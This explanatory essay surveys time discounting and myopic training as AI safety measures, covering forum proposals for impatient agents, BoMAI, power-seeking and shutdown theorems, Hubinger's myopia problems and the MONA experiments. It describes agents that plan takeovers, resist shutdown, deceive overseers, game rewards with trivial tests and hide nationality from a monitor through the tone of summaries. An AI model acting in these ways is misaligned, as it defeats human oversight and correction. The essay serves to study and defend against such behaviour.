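| Discount rate | Prize 10 times as large | Prize 6 × 10²⁶ times as large | Prize 6 × 10²⁹ times as large |
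|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent a year | 22 years | 585 years | 651 years |
| 35 per cent an hour | 5.3 hours | 143 hours | 159 hours |
| 90 per cent a second | 1 second | 27 seconds | 30 seconds |

### Why speed matters more than the size of the prize

The delay an agent will accept grows with the logarithm of G, so making the prize a thousand times larger adds only 10 half-lives. At a discount rate of 35 per cent an hour, a prize of 10⁵⁶ paperclips, roughly one for every gram of ordinary matter in the observable universe, would raise the break-even delay from 6 days to 12.

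The agent's speed matters much more than the size of the prize. The 168-hour plan would become worthwhile if the prize were about 45,000 times larger, or if the agent finished 15 per cent sooner. Halving the plan's duration has the same effect as multiplying the prize by 5 × 10¹⁵. A designer can therefore misjudge the prize by a factor of a thousand and do little damage, but has to know fairly accurately how fast the agent could act. That is hard to estimate for an agent more capable than any that people have observed.

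Whether the discount deters the agent also depends on how much it must give up now. G is the later gain divided by that amount, so G grows without limit as the amount approaches zero. At a discount rate of 35 per cent an hour, the week-long takeover has a present value of 0.00022 paperclips, and the AI would still start it if it had to give up less than that. The discount does not deter the AI if one message sets the plan in motion and the AI has nothing better to do at that moment.

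A plan might also produce gains along the way. Suppose an agent can use its resources to get more resources, and they double every d hours. After a delay T, the reward has grown by a factor of 2^(T/d), so the break-even rule reduces to d < h. This means that if resources double in less than a half-life, it is worth reinvesting them for as long as the growth lasts. A program that copies itself onto other computers could conceivably double its number of copies in minutes, far less than the half-life of 1.6 hours.

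The comparison between stealing and taking over also leaves out the paperclips that the AI could make honestly. If the designers switch it off for stealing, it loses that future production. At a discount rate of 35 per cent an hour, steady production is worth about 2.3 hours of output to the AI, so an AI that makes more than about 4.3 paperclips an hour would rather keep making them than steal 10. The designers would have to offer more than 2.3 hours' production as bait.

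*Two Stupid AI Alignment Ideas* also suggests limiting the prize. If the first paperclip brings a reward of 1, the second 0.5, the third 0.25 and so on, the total can never exceed 2. Ten paperclips now are worth 1.998, while the whole universe in paperclips a minute later is worth 1.986, so the AI takes the ten. G falls to 1.001, and the break-even delay falls from 143 hours to about 8 seconds. This discourages waiting far more than a higher discount rate would, but it depends on the bait being worth nearly as much as the limit. With a single paperclip as bait, G is 2 and the AI would wait up to 1.6 hours.

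### A deadline instead of a rate

*Can time preferences make AI safe?* proposes a sudden cut-off for an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Its designers give it a utility function meant to reward truthful answers, and at a set time the function drops to zero and stays there. No prize after the deadline, however large, can affect the oracle's choices, so the designers no longer need to estimate G.

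If the deadline falls between t₁ and t₂, the oracle has time to think of a deceptive strategy but not to profit from it. The post suggests that it might then describe the strategy to people, if doing so gives it some utility before the deadline. Such an oracle could perhaps also monitor other AI systems.

A deadline can be less restrictive than a steep discount rate. Deterring an hour-long takeover with exponential discounting requires a half-life of 40 seconds, which leaves almost no weight on anything half an hour away. An oracle with a one-hour deadline can spend half an hour on a difficult question without penalty. However, it can also carry out a takeover that takes only 50 minutes, because a payoff in the last minute counts as much as one in the first, so the designers still have to know t₂.

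After the deadline, every policy has a utility of zero, so the utility function gives the oracle no reason to prefer one action to another. Its operators would have to stop it or set a new deadline. The oracle also needs a reliable clock that it can't alter, and the post suggests one based on radioactive decay.

### The agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, combine a deadline with a physical barrier. Their agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. It works in episodes with a fixed number of steps. It maximises the total reward in the current episode, without discounting, and ignores later ones.

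If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps bring a reward of 0. The agent therefore cannot affect the outside world until its rewards for the episode are settled, so gaining power there would come too late to increase them.

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, is a contrasting case. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) argue in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* that AIXI would probably come to believe, correctly, that its reward depends on which key somebody presses on a certain computer. If some policy would let AIXI take over the world and control that key, it would find and follow that policy.

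In the forum proposals, designers must guess how quickly an agent could take over. BoMAI's room removes the need to guess, because even an extremely fast agent can't affect the outside world before the episode ends. This works only if the room lets no information out and the computer is safe from tampering.

One loophole remains even if the room is secure. The agent has to learn what determines its rewards, and it might suppose that its reward is whatever number is stored in the computer's memory, rather than the number the operator entered. If nobody has ever altered the memory, both hypotheses fit the agent's experience equally well. An agent that believed its reward was the stored number might trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later changed that number.

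Cohen and colleagues address this by multiplying each hypothesis's prior probability by a factor β, less than 1, for every unit of memory it needs to predict events during an episode. A hypothesis that models the outside world throughout the episode should need more memory than one in which the outside world stays frozen until the door opens. A small β should therefore lead the agent to reject the hypotheses under which outside power is useful.

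They prove two main results:

- **Capability.** BoMAI eventually collects at least as much reward per episode as a human mentor who chooses its actions in some episodes. It asks the mentor for help when it expects to learn enough from doing so, and the probability of asking falls to zero. The proof assumes that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are both among the agent's hypotheses.
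- **Safety.** As β approaches zero, the probability approaches 1 that the agent will eventually plan using only hypotheses in which outside events can't affect the current episode's rewards. This assumes that every sufficiently accurate hypothesis of the dangerous kind needs more memory than the true one.

Some indirect evidence supports the memory assumption. Among agents that scored above the median on a public leaderboard of learning tasks, those in larger environments used more memory. The safety result does not cover how long "eventually" takes or what the agent might do before then. The agent is also "not remotely tractable", because it has to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives.

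BoMAI's short horizon removes the motive for deception that would be rewarded only after the episode ends, but the agent can still gain from deception within the episode. If the operator asks it to solve a problem, it is rewarded for a convincing answer, even if the answer is wrong in ways the operator can't detect. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, since operators who discover a bad answer can adjust their methods and try again.

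### Power-seeking at different discount factors

The forum proposals start from particular goals, such as making paperclips. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, ask what most goals would lead an agent to do. They study Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions, and assume that the agent follows an optimal policy. They define the power of a state s as

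POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × the average of [V(s) − R(s)]

The average covers a range of possible reward functions. V(s) is the largest expected discounted sum of rewards the agent can get starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the agent can't influence because it is already there. The factor in front turns the sum into an average reward per step.

In one of their examples, rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. A shutdown state, which the agent can never leave, has a power of 1/2 at every γ. A state where the agent can stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two random numbers. In a third state, the agent can stay or visit a neighbouring state but must come straight back. Its power is close to 2/3 when γ is near 0, because an impatient agent cares only about the next step. It falls to 7/12 as γ approaches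 1, because a patient agent also considers later steps, and it can spend only half of them in the neighbouring state.

An impatient agent may seek a different kind of power from a patient one. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) suggests that greedy policies might gather short-term power, while far-sighted policies gather long-term power.

Some of Turner and colleagues' theorems hold for every γ from 0 to 1. They show that if the futures open to the agent after one action include a copy of those open after another, the first action tends to be optimal. Here "tends" means that, for any reward function, the first action is optimal under at least as many reassignments of the rewards among the states as the second. But the copy has to match step by step, and few environments are symmetrical enough for that.

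Their main result on shutdown needs less symmetry but covers only agents that maximise average reward over unlimited time, the limit as γ approaches 1. Such agents tend to avoid shutdown because it prevents them from ending up anywhere else. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions make it optimal not to die immediately. Power changes continuously with γ, so an action that gains power at γ = 1 also gains it when γ is close enough to 1. The claim that optimal agents with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources is a conjecture.

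Steeper discounting can make an agent more likely to shut down, as a small example shows. Suppose an agent can either shut down, which brings a reward of d at every later step, or keep running, which brings a reward of u for one step and then m per step in the best of three permanent states. Each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. With a discount factor of γ, the agent keeps running if (1−γ)u + γm is greater than d, which has a probability of 0.5 + γ/4. This probability is about 75 per cent at γ = 0.99, 52.5 per cent at γ = 0.1, and 50 per cent at γ = 0.

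Steep discounting weakens the agent's tendency to avoid shutdown in this example, but never makes it favour shutting down. The γ in the formula is the discount factor per step. An agent that discounts reward by 90 per cent per second and takes thirty steps a second therefore has a γ of 0.93, and it keeps running in 73 per cent of cases.

Critics doubt that counting reward functions helps predict how real systems will behave. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that what an agent would do under most rearrangements of its values is little guide to what it will do with the values it has. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good reward functions, but think it may be hard to find ones that don't reward harmful power-seeking. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider only goals that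 fit the rewards an agent received in training. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that an agent with such a goal is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

### Patience and the shutdown button

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, considers an agent that already has preferences and can interfere with a button that shuts it down. His first theorem covers situations where the agent gives up nothing by interfering. Under six conditions on its preferences and planning, an agent that prefers to keep running will try to prevent people from pressing the button, and one that prefers to shut down will try to cause them to press it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that many agents plausibly expect to do more good if they keep running. Impatience doesn't prevent interference in these situations, because interfering requires no sacrifice from the agent.

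Thornley's third theorem concerns interference that requires the agent to give something up. It assumes that the agent can compare any two outcomes, that its preferences are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C), and that they don't depend on what other options are available. It also assumes that the agent cares only about when the button is pressed and how much utility it gets at each step.

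Suppose the agent would sacrifice some utility now to get more later, and would rather keep running than shut down. It prefers making the sacrifice and running to running without it, and running without it to shutting down. By transitivity, it would make the sacrifice to avoid being shut down. If it would rather shut down, a similar argument shows that it would give something up to bring that about. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up to influence whether it is shut down.

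Thornley illustrates this with an agent that discovers facts. He argues that, to be reasonably useful, the agent should prefer discovering 101 facts at the second step to 50 at the first. If it gets nothing from a step in which it discovers no facts, it will also give up 50 facts at the first step to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101. With exponential discounting, any agent with γ above 50/101, or about 0.495, will make this trade. An agent with γ = 0.1 would give up at most 10 facts. Steeper discounting reduces the amount an agent will give up to prevent shutdown, but that amount reaches zero only at γ = 0.

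An agent with no patience would care only about the next step, which lasts only as long as one action. Thornley expects such an agent to appear to be "flailing wildly". He considers training impatient agents a promising approach, but warns that at every degree of impatience, people give up either some of their ability to shut the agent down or some of its usefulness. For the approach to work, people would have to ensure that interfering with the shutdown button always requires a greater sacrifice than the agent is willing to make.

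### The cost in capability

Steep discounting discourages useful investments along with dangerous ones. *Two Stupid AI Alignment Ideas* acknowledges that an impatient AI might never become very intelligent, because it would see improving its own thinking as a waste of time. Suppose an agent could stop working to study and then produce more per hour. At a discount rate of 35 per cent an hour, an hour of study is worthwhile only if it raises output by at least 54 per cent, and a day of study only if it raises output about 31,000-fold. At 90 per cent per second, a minute of study would have to raise output by a factor of 10⁶⁰.

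If the AI stays simple for this reason, its designers can learn little from testing it about the capable AI that worries them. The objection is weaker when an outside training process makes the agent capable, since the agent then doesn't have to choose to learn. But it could still be bad at tasks whose rewards come late. In the OpenAI Five experiments, copies trained with longer horizons won more games, up to a point. It is also unclear whether an outside training process can produce an agent that really ignores the distant future.

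A commenter on the same post objects that people discount the future much less steeply and want an AI that gives them what they actually want. Designers might learn something from an extremely impatient AI, but they would have to remove that impatience before putting the AI to real use. In line with this, the proposal with the 100 half-lives suggests gradually lengthening the half-life as people grow more confident in the AI.

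The break-even rule shows a danger in lowering the discount rate. The paperclip maker needs 168 hours to take over the world. At 31 per cent an hour, the takeover is worth about 5 paperclips today, so the AI steals the resources for 10 paperclips and gives itself away. At 30 per cent, the takeover is worth about 57, so the AI leaves the resources alone and pursues the takeover instead. Designers who lowered the rate from 31 to 30 per cent would see the AI stop stealing, and might conclude that it was safe to lower the rate further.

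## Does training with a short horizon produce an agent that cares only about the near future?

The paperclip maker in these examples is impatient by assumption, because its discount rate is part of its goal. Developers can't write goals into a neural network this way. They choose rewards and a discount factor for its training, and the training algorithm adjusts the network so that its behaviour earns more discounted reward. If the horizon is short, training never reinforces behaviour for its distant consequences, but the trained system may still care about the distant future.

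In *Open Problems in Myopia*, Hubinger distinguishes myopic training, which rewards a system only for near results, from myopic cognition, in which the system pursues only near results. Myopic training might produce myopic cognition but does not guarantee it. Suppose one chatbot wants each answer to score well, while another wants to be running on millions of computers next year and expects good scores to get it there. Both give the same answers in training and receive the same rewards, so training does nothing to turn the second chatbot into the first.

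A system trained with a short horizon can also produce behaviour that spans a longer one. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out that language models learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of one) and still write coherent paragraphs. The models learn from text by people who planned their paragraphs, so a model that predicts each token well reproduces much of that planning.

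### Why an agent that values only the present might not press the button

Even an agent that values only the present episode may act as if it cared about later ones. Hubinger illustrates this with a button that gives a reward of 1 in this episode and −10 in the next. An agent that weights the next episode by γ presses the button if 1 is greater than 10γ, so it should press for any γ below 0.1. Refraining resembles deception, because both give up reward now for more reward later. Hubinger therefore wants agents that reliably press the button.

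Suppose the same agent faces the button in every episode and gives no weight to the next episode. It knows that its predecessor reasoned the same way about the same problem, so the two probably made the same choice. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, and its reward for this episode is 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained too, and its reward is 0. It therefore refrains, even though it cares only about its reward in this episode. Treating one's own choice as evidence about what similar agents choose is known as superrationality.

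The two choices don't have to match every time. If they match with probability p, pressing has an expected reward of 1 − 10p and refraining has an expected reward of −10(1 − p). Refraining is better whenever p is above 0.55.

Whether the agent reasons like this depends on its decision theory. Causal decision theory counts only an action's effects. The agent can't change what its predecessor did, so under this theory pressing is always worth 1 more than not pressing. Hubinger suggests looking for a deliberately "dumb decision theory" that never cooperates with copies of itself. Causal decision theory comes close, but an agent that uses it does worse in many problems of this kind and so might rewrite itself to use another theory. An agent that values only the present episode would have less reason to do so, since most of the benefit would come later.

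Uncertainty about the time can have the same effect as superrationality. In another version of the example, pressing the button gives a reward of 1 now and −10 in every episode after the thousandth. An agent that knows it is in episode 5 presses the button. If it thinks there is a probability q that it is already past episode 1,000, pressing has an expected reward of 1 − 10q, so it doesn't press when q is above 10 per cent. Hubinger applies this reasoning to an agent that can't tell whether it is in training or in use. Such an agent might deceive people because it expects to gain more than it loses by doing so, even though it cares only about the present.

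An agent might also be unsure whether it is real. Suppose it can press a stop button, which gives it a reward of 1 and ends everything, or a deference button, which gives it a reward of -1 and its predecessor a reward of 10. If it is sure that it exists, it should press the stop button. But its predecessor might be simulating it to decide whether to let it exist, in which case deferring would improve its chances of existing. Hubinger suggests that Cohen and colleagues' boxed agent, BoMAI, might avoid such reasoning because it plans with only its most probable model of the world.

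A short-sighted agent could also have the wrong goal. An agent that wants only to avoid pressing the button at each moment is perfectly short-sighted and never presses it. For any sequence of actions, some short-sighted utility function makes that sequence best, so knowing that an agent is short-sighted is never enough to show that it is safe. A more worrying goal would be to do well in the training process itself. Hubinger doubts that this matters much in practice, because such a goal is more complicated than most training objectives and small improvements in performance are unlikely to lead to it.

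These arguments are thought experiments about agents that can reason about their own copies. They show that a preference for the present does not logically guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but they cannot be used to estimate how often a trained system would reason in these ways.

### Short-horizon training with an overseer's approval

Farquhar and colleagues test more narrowly whether short-horizon training stops a system from learning certain unwanted strategies. They focus on reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. A hack can take one action, as when a chatbot tells users what they want to hear, or several, as when an agent disables a sensor and later collects a reward that depends on what the sensor detects. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by changing the reward once they notice the problem, which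 doesn't work if they can't tell that anything is wrong.

Their method is called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts an agent to increase the discounted sum of all its rewards, while MONA adjusts it to increase

r₀ + a₀

Here r₀ is the immediate reward and a₀ is an overseer's estimate of how much the current action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. MONA ignores all later rewards, as if γ were 0, so training can favor farsighted actions only through the overseer's estimate. An agent can still learn to take the first step of a long plan, but only if the overseer can see why that step is useful.

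The overseer can be a person, a program or another AI system, and can take as long as necessary to judge an action. But the approval must not depend on what happened after the action. Otherwise the overseer could approve a plan it doesn't understand because the results were good.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent choosing an action has an incentive to influence the immediate state, reward and approval, but not later states or rewards. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action.

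The MONA paper also proves that the method can perform well. If the approval equals the reward that an expert would go on to collect, the agent does at least as well as the expert. If it equals the reward that an optimal agent would collect, MONA finds an optimal policy. But if the reward is faulty, an optimal policy may be a reward hack, and an overseer who predicted future rewards perfectly would then approve the steps that lead to it.

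### Three comparisons with ordinary reinforcement learning

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model judged whether the tests were valid and correct, but had no instructions to check whether they covered the whole problem. The reward for the code was based on the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 per character. The reward for the tests counted a tenth as much as the reward for the code, so an agent that planned over both steps could gain a lot by writing tests that were easy to pass.

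Farquhar and colleagues trained a model on 649 problems, evaluated it on another 500, and ran each method with ten random seeds. They told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at such problems for training to improve it. For the first 300 to 400 training steps, both methods improved the code. By about step 500, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was writing trivial tests. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, already in order. Its code returned the list unchanged. That code was eight characters shorter than code that sorted the list, which reduced the penalty by 0.016.

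The MONA model wrote more varied tests and sorted the list. It earned less training reward but did better on high-quality tests that neither model had seen. Both models tried trivial tests during training, but only ordinary reinforcement learning made them more common.

The second experiment used invented loan applications. The model first summarised an application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that the right decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, while the applicant's cash flow indicated the right decision only 70 per cent of the time. A right decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

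The MONA model reached roughly that limit. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded it, although the monitor hardly ever penalised either model. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary model's performance dropped sharply, showing that it was using nationality. It seems to have hidden the information in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor's penalty had little effect on this. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, and the model still hid the information in the same way.

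The third experiment used a simple computer game on a grid, usually four squares by four. An agent receives 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 at each step. The designers want it to push in one box, and a camera ends the episode when it detects this. If the agent first uses a box to block the camera, it can push in both. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, so pushing in two boxes earns at least 1.5 in total, while pushing in one earns less than 1. An agent that plans over the whole episode therefore blocks the camera whenever it can. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as the designers intended.

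Farquhar and colleagues then started MONA training from an agent that always blocked the camera. The agent stopped blocking it and learned to push in a single box, in about as many steps as an agent that started from scratch. MONA can therefore remove a reward hack as well as make an agent less likely to discover one.

In another environment, pairs of agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried various forms of collusion but settled on honest bidding under both ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA, so the experiment didn't show whether MONA prevents collusion.

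### The length of the horizon

A designer can choose a horizon of M steps, where M is between one step and the whole episode. The agent then learns from rewards in the next M steps and from the overseer's approval at the end of them. Unlike discounting, this can give rewards within the horizon nearly full weight while giving later ones none.

In the camera game, longer horizons made the agent more likely to solve the task but also more likely to block the camera. Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval from a policy that behaves as intended, then added random noise to imitate a less reliable overseer. A horizon of one step worked well when the approval was accurate, but the agent needed a longer horizon when it was noisier. Even with noisier approval, some horizons produced good performance without the agent blocking the camera. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon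 to solve the task but was less likely to block the camera than with very noisy approval.

The safe range also depended on how difficult the hack was. In a version of the game with four boxes, the agent had to use one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before the agent learned the hack. Outside such a game, designers don't know how many steps the easiest hack takes. Designers in the forum proposals have a similar problem, because they have to estimate how quickly an agent could take over.

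A longer horizon does not always bring more reward. Farquhar and colleagues give a three-step problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns a total of 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. The better path happens to begin with the more attractive first step, but the agent that looks further ahead chooses the other path because of the rewards at the next step.

For a similar reason, they state that MONA doesn't guarantee protection against multi-step reward hacking, even if the optimisation is perfect. The first step of a hack might earn a high immediate reward or approval for some unrelated reason. The agent could then complete the hack, possibly without looking further ahead than its horizon allows. They consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for such plans. They also warn that a model might pursue reward hacks because of a character its developers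 have given it, even if reinforcement learning doesn't encourage them.

### Objections to MONA

Daniel Filan, who hosts an AI safety podcast, raised several objections in an interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's developers. One was that if the first step in the programming experiment rewarded only correctness, ten trivial tests would earn as much as ten thorough ones, and MONA would give the model no reason to prefer the thorough ones. Lindner agreed that the rewards would be similar, but expected that the model would not start out writing trivial tests and that training would not push it towards them. He thought the language model judging the tests probably also favoured thorough ones, as a human overseer would. The team had not run the experiment with a reward for correctness alone.

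The result therefore depends on the overseer preferring good first steps. This preference can be weak, because a MONA agent gains nothing later to make up for even a small loss of approval now. But if the first step of a hack looks as good as an honest first step, the agent's behavior depends on its earlier habits and on chance.

MONA also doesn't prevent hacks within a single step. In the programming experiment, the model sometimes wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The penalty for long code discouraged this. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect, if designers keep each step small enough to evaluate.

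Filan also raised an objection that Richard Ngo made in 2020. Suppose an AI system writes a novel that will turn out to be propaganda for AI. An overseer reads the first paragraph, imagines the finished book selling well, and approves. The approval rewards the first step of a plan that the overseer would reject if they understood it. Lindner accepted that such a plan could be optimal under MONA, but thought training was unlikely to find it, because the overseer would have to be good enough at prediction to see that the plan would succeed without noticing how. He conceded that this could happen with a prediction market, where some traders might foresee the high reward but have no reason to explain what was wrong with the plan.

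In a related failure, short-horizon training did not prevent the hack with the loan applications once the approval contained information about outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues replaced the monitor's judgement with the reward that a frozen copy of the model earned when it used each summary to make the decision. The model being trained still learned from one step at a time, but it soon began to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, because this led the copy to make more profitable decisions.

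MONA also limits an agent's capability. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it could have learned "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016 and which baffled experts before proving brilliant. Filan thought this example overstated the loss, because commentators at the time took the move seriously once they had seen it. He proposed training a Go program with approval from a strong amateur and measuring how far it could surpass its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for today's systems, because developers can probably still detect and correct their reward hacks. Lindner said he most wanted to see realistic demonstrations, since nobody would build a coding agent the way the experiment did.

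These experiments measure what the agents learned to do, not what they wanted. Episodes lasted 2 steps with language models and at most 50 in the camera game, and the agents could not affect anything after an episode ended. The agent that stopped blocking the camera had a habit that MONA did not reward. But a model with a goal for next year might never take an action that lowers its reward or approval, so MONA would have no behavior to correct.

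### Discount factors in language-model training

Most chatbot training has a short horizon. Lindner told Filan that training from human feedback is "kind of MONA already", because developers typically optimise one response at a time. The horizon is longer when developers train a model to complete a task over many steps.

Developers rarely discount rewards within a response. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training methods, reports that nearly all frameworks set γ to 1. A response has a limited length, so its total reward is finite without a discount. The model often receives a single reward at the end, for a correct answer or a passed test. With γ = 1, that reward is the same whether the answer takes 100 tokens or 10,000.

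A γ of 1 gives full weight to all rewards within an episode, but the sum excludes rewards from other episodes. Training with a γ of 1 therefore doesn't necessarily encourage a model to plan for the distant future. BoMAI weights rewards the same way, but its designers specify this as the agent's own preference rather than as a training rule.

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, set γ below 1 to make models reason more briefly. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer often produce far more text than they need, which costs time and computing power. If a model writes K tokens of reasoning, its total reward is

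R = γᴷ × (reward for a correct answer) + (reward for correct formatting)

Only the reasoning tokens count toward K. When the researchers discounted the whole response instead, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell by 0.5 to 1 per cent, because the model sometimes left out formatting or dropped zeros from long numbers.

The discount affects accuracy as well as length. For γ close to 1, a policy that succeeds with probability p and takes L steps when it succeeds has a value of about

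p × [1 − (1−γ)(L−1)]

Ayoub and colleagues prove that if there are finitely many policies and the discount factor γ is close enough to 1, the best policy has the highest possible success rate and, among policies with that rate, the shortest average path to success. With a lower γ, a policy that takes shorter paths but succeeds less often can be the best one.

Suppose a model can reason for 500 tokens and be right 90 per cent of the time, or for 300 tokens and be right 88 per cent of the time. With γ = 0.9999, the extra 200 tokens multiply the reward by 0.980, and the longer reasoning still has a slightly higher expected reward. With γ = 0.9995, they multiply it by 0.905, and the shorter reasoning has the higher expected reward. The two are equal when the half-life is about 6,200 tokens, so a discount can reduce accuracy even when its half-life is 12 times the length of the longer reasoning.

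Ayoub and colleagues trained four models with and without a discount. Because discounted models write less, the researchers let them generate more answers in training where necessary, so both versions learned from similar amounts of text. The table gives the average response length and the share of problems each model solved at the first attempt.

| Model | Test | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, γ below 1 | Solved, γ = 1 | Solved, γ below 1 |
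|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 218 | 170 | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 125 | 109 | 80.9% | 81.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 491 | 385 | 64.8% | 64.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 328 | 258 | 24.5% | 24.8% |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 1,134 | 716 | 51.0% | 61.0% |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 1,264 | 800 | 14.0% | 19.3% |
| Phi-4 | Minerva | 554 | 318 | 28.5% | 29.9% |
| Phi-4 | Olympiad | 1,060 | 708 | 36.9% | 35.7% |
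| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 737 | 582 | 50.0% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 891 | 700 | 10.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Minerva | 522 | 437 | 27.2% | 27.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Olympiad | 798 | 684 | 35.1% | 34.8% |

Responses became 13 to 43 per cent shorter, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.2 percentage points. However, the researchers had chosen the discount that gave the shortest responses among those that matched the undiscounted model's accuracy in training. The results show that, for these models and problems, a discount could shorten responses without reducing accuracy in training, and that it reduced accuracy only slightly, if at all, on problems outside the training set.

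Ayoub and colleagues varied γ for a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, and found that steeper discounting (lower γ) reliably shortened its responses but could reduce its accuracy. They also warn that if training changes a model too quickly, the model can learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason. To prevent this, they penalised it for moving too far from a recent version of itself.

The discounts that Ayoub and colleagues consider useful are much milder than the rates in safety proposals. At 50 tokens a second, γ = 0.9995 corresponds to a discount rate of 2.5 per cent per second. A rate of 90 per cent per second would require γ = 0.955, and a correct answer after 200 tokens of reasoning would then earn only a ten-thousandth of the full reward.

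Shorter answers don't show that these models became impatient, because a model that had merely learned a concise style would also write them. The experiments can't distinguish the two explanations, since γ enters the reward only through the number of reasoning tokens, and Ayoub and colleagues did not ask the models to choose between earlier and later rewards. They note that a small penalty for each token would have the same effect as the discount, and few people would say that a model trained with such a penalty cares less about the future. Offering a model a choice between a smaller reward now and a larger one later would test its time preferences more directly.

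### Discounting as protection against poor forecasts

A lower γ can also make learning more reliable when data are limited. Suppose an agent has learned a model of its environment that predicts each next state correctly 99 per cent of the time, and that one error ruins the rest of the forecast. A forecast 69 steps ahead is then right only about half the time. With γ = 0.99, half the total weight falls on rewards more than 69 steps away, so the agent bases much of its choice on forecasts that are probably wrong. With γ = 0.9, half the weight falls within the first 7 steps, where forecasts are right at least 93 per cent of the time.

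Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Nan Jiang and others, *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, which examines short-horizon planning as a protection against overfitting, or mistaking accidents of the data for general rules. They distinguish overfitting from reward hacking, which can happen even when an agent's forecasts are perfect, because the reward itself is flawed. Yang and colleagues also mention this protection against overfitting, but note that researchers have not yet applied such findings systematically to language models.

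A designer may lower γ to compensate for the agent's poor forecasts and still care about later rewards as much as earlier ones. The designer can raise γ again as the agent gathers more data.

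## What harm does a steeply discounting agent leave for later?

An agent that won't wait a week for a huge prize also won't give up much now to prevent a huge loss next week. Suppose an action brings a gain of g now and a harm of C after a delay T. An agent with a discount rate of d takes the action whenever

C(1 − d)^T < g

An agent that discounts by 90 per cent per second gives a harm ten seconds away a weight of 10⁻¹⁰, so it accepts a harm up to ten billion times as large as the immediate gain. If it gets a small reward for throwing a brick that will hit someone in the face two seconds later, it throws the brick unless it counts the injury as at least a hundred times as bad as the reward is good.

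An agent with a milder discount rate makes the same trades at longer delays. One that discounts at 35 per cent an hour accepts a harm up to 31,000 times as large as an immediate gain if the harm is a day away. At 10 per cent a year, it accepts a harm up to 38,000 times as large if the harm is a century away. Each half-life of delay doubles the harm the agent will accept and halves the value it places on a takeover.

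A steeply discounting agent gives permanent harm little more weight than the harm's first moments. If a leak does damage of c every second from time T onward, the discounted total is cγ^T/(1−γ), where γ is the discount factor per second. At a discount rate of 90 per cent per second, γ is 0.1, and damage that never ends counts only 1.11 times as much as its first second.

The agent measures C in its own rewards, so the inequality describes an agent that cares about what it destroys. A paperclip maker with no regard for people will harm them at any discount rate, though a steep rate may make it safer by ruling out its larger plans. Even an agent whose rewards match human values perfectly at each moment can do enormous damage if it discounts steeply.

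The paperclip maker can even sacrifice its own future production. A commenter on *Two Stupid AI Alignment Ideas* points out that it would accept a plan that makes a few paperclips immediately and destroys the universe tomorrow. At a discount rate of 35 per cent an hour, it values all its production from tomorrow onward at less than one paperclip now, unless it expects to make more than about 13,000 an hour.

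Raising the discount rate does not always make an agent accept more harm, because the gain may also be delayed. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which one branch brings 10 immediately and the other brings 0, then 50, then −50. The second branch is worth 50γ − 50γ², which is more than 10 only if γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. A patient agent avoids it because of the loss at the end, and a very impatient one avoids it because the 50 comes too late.

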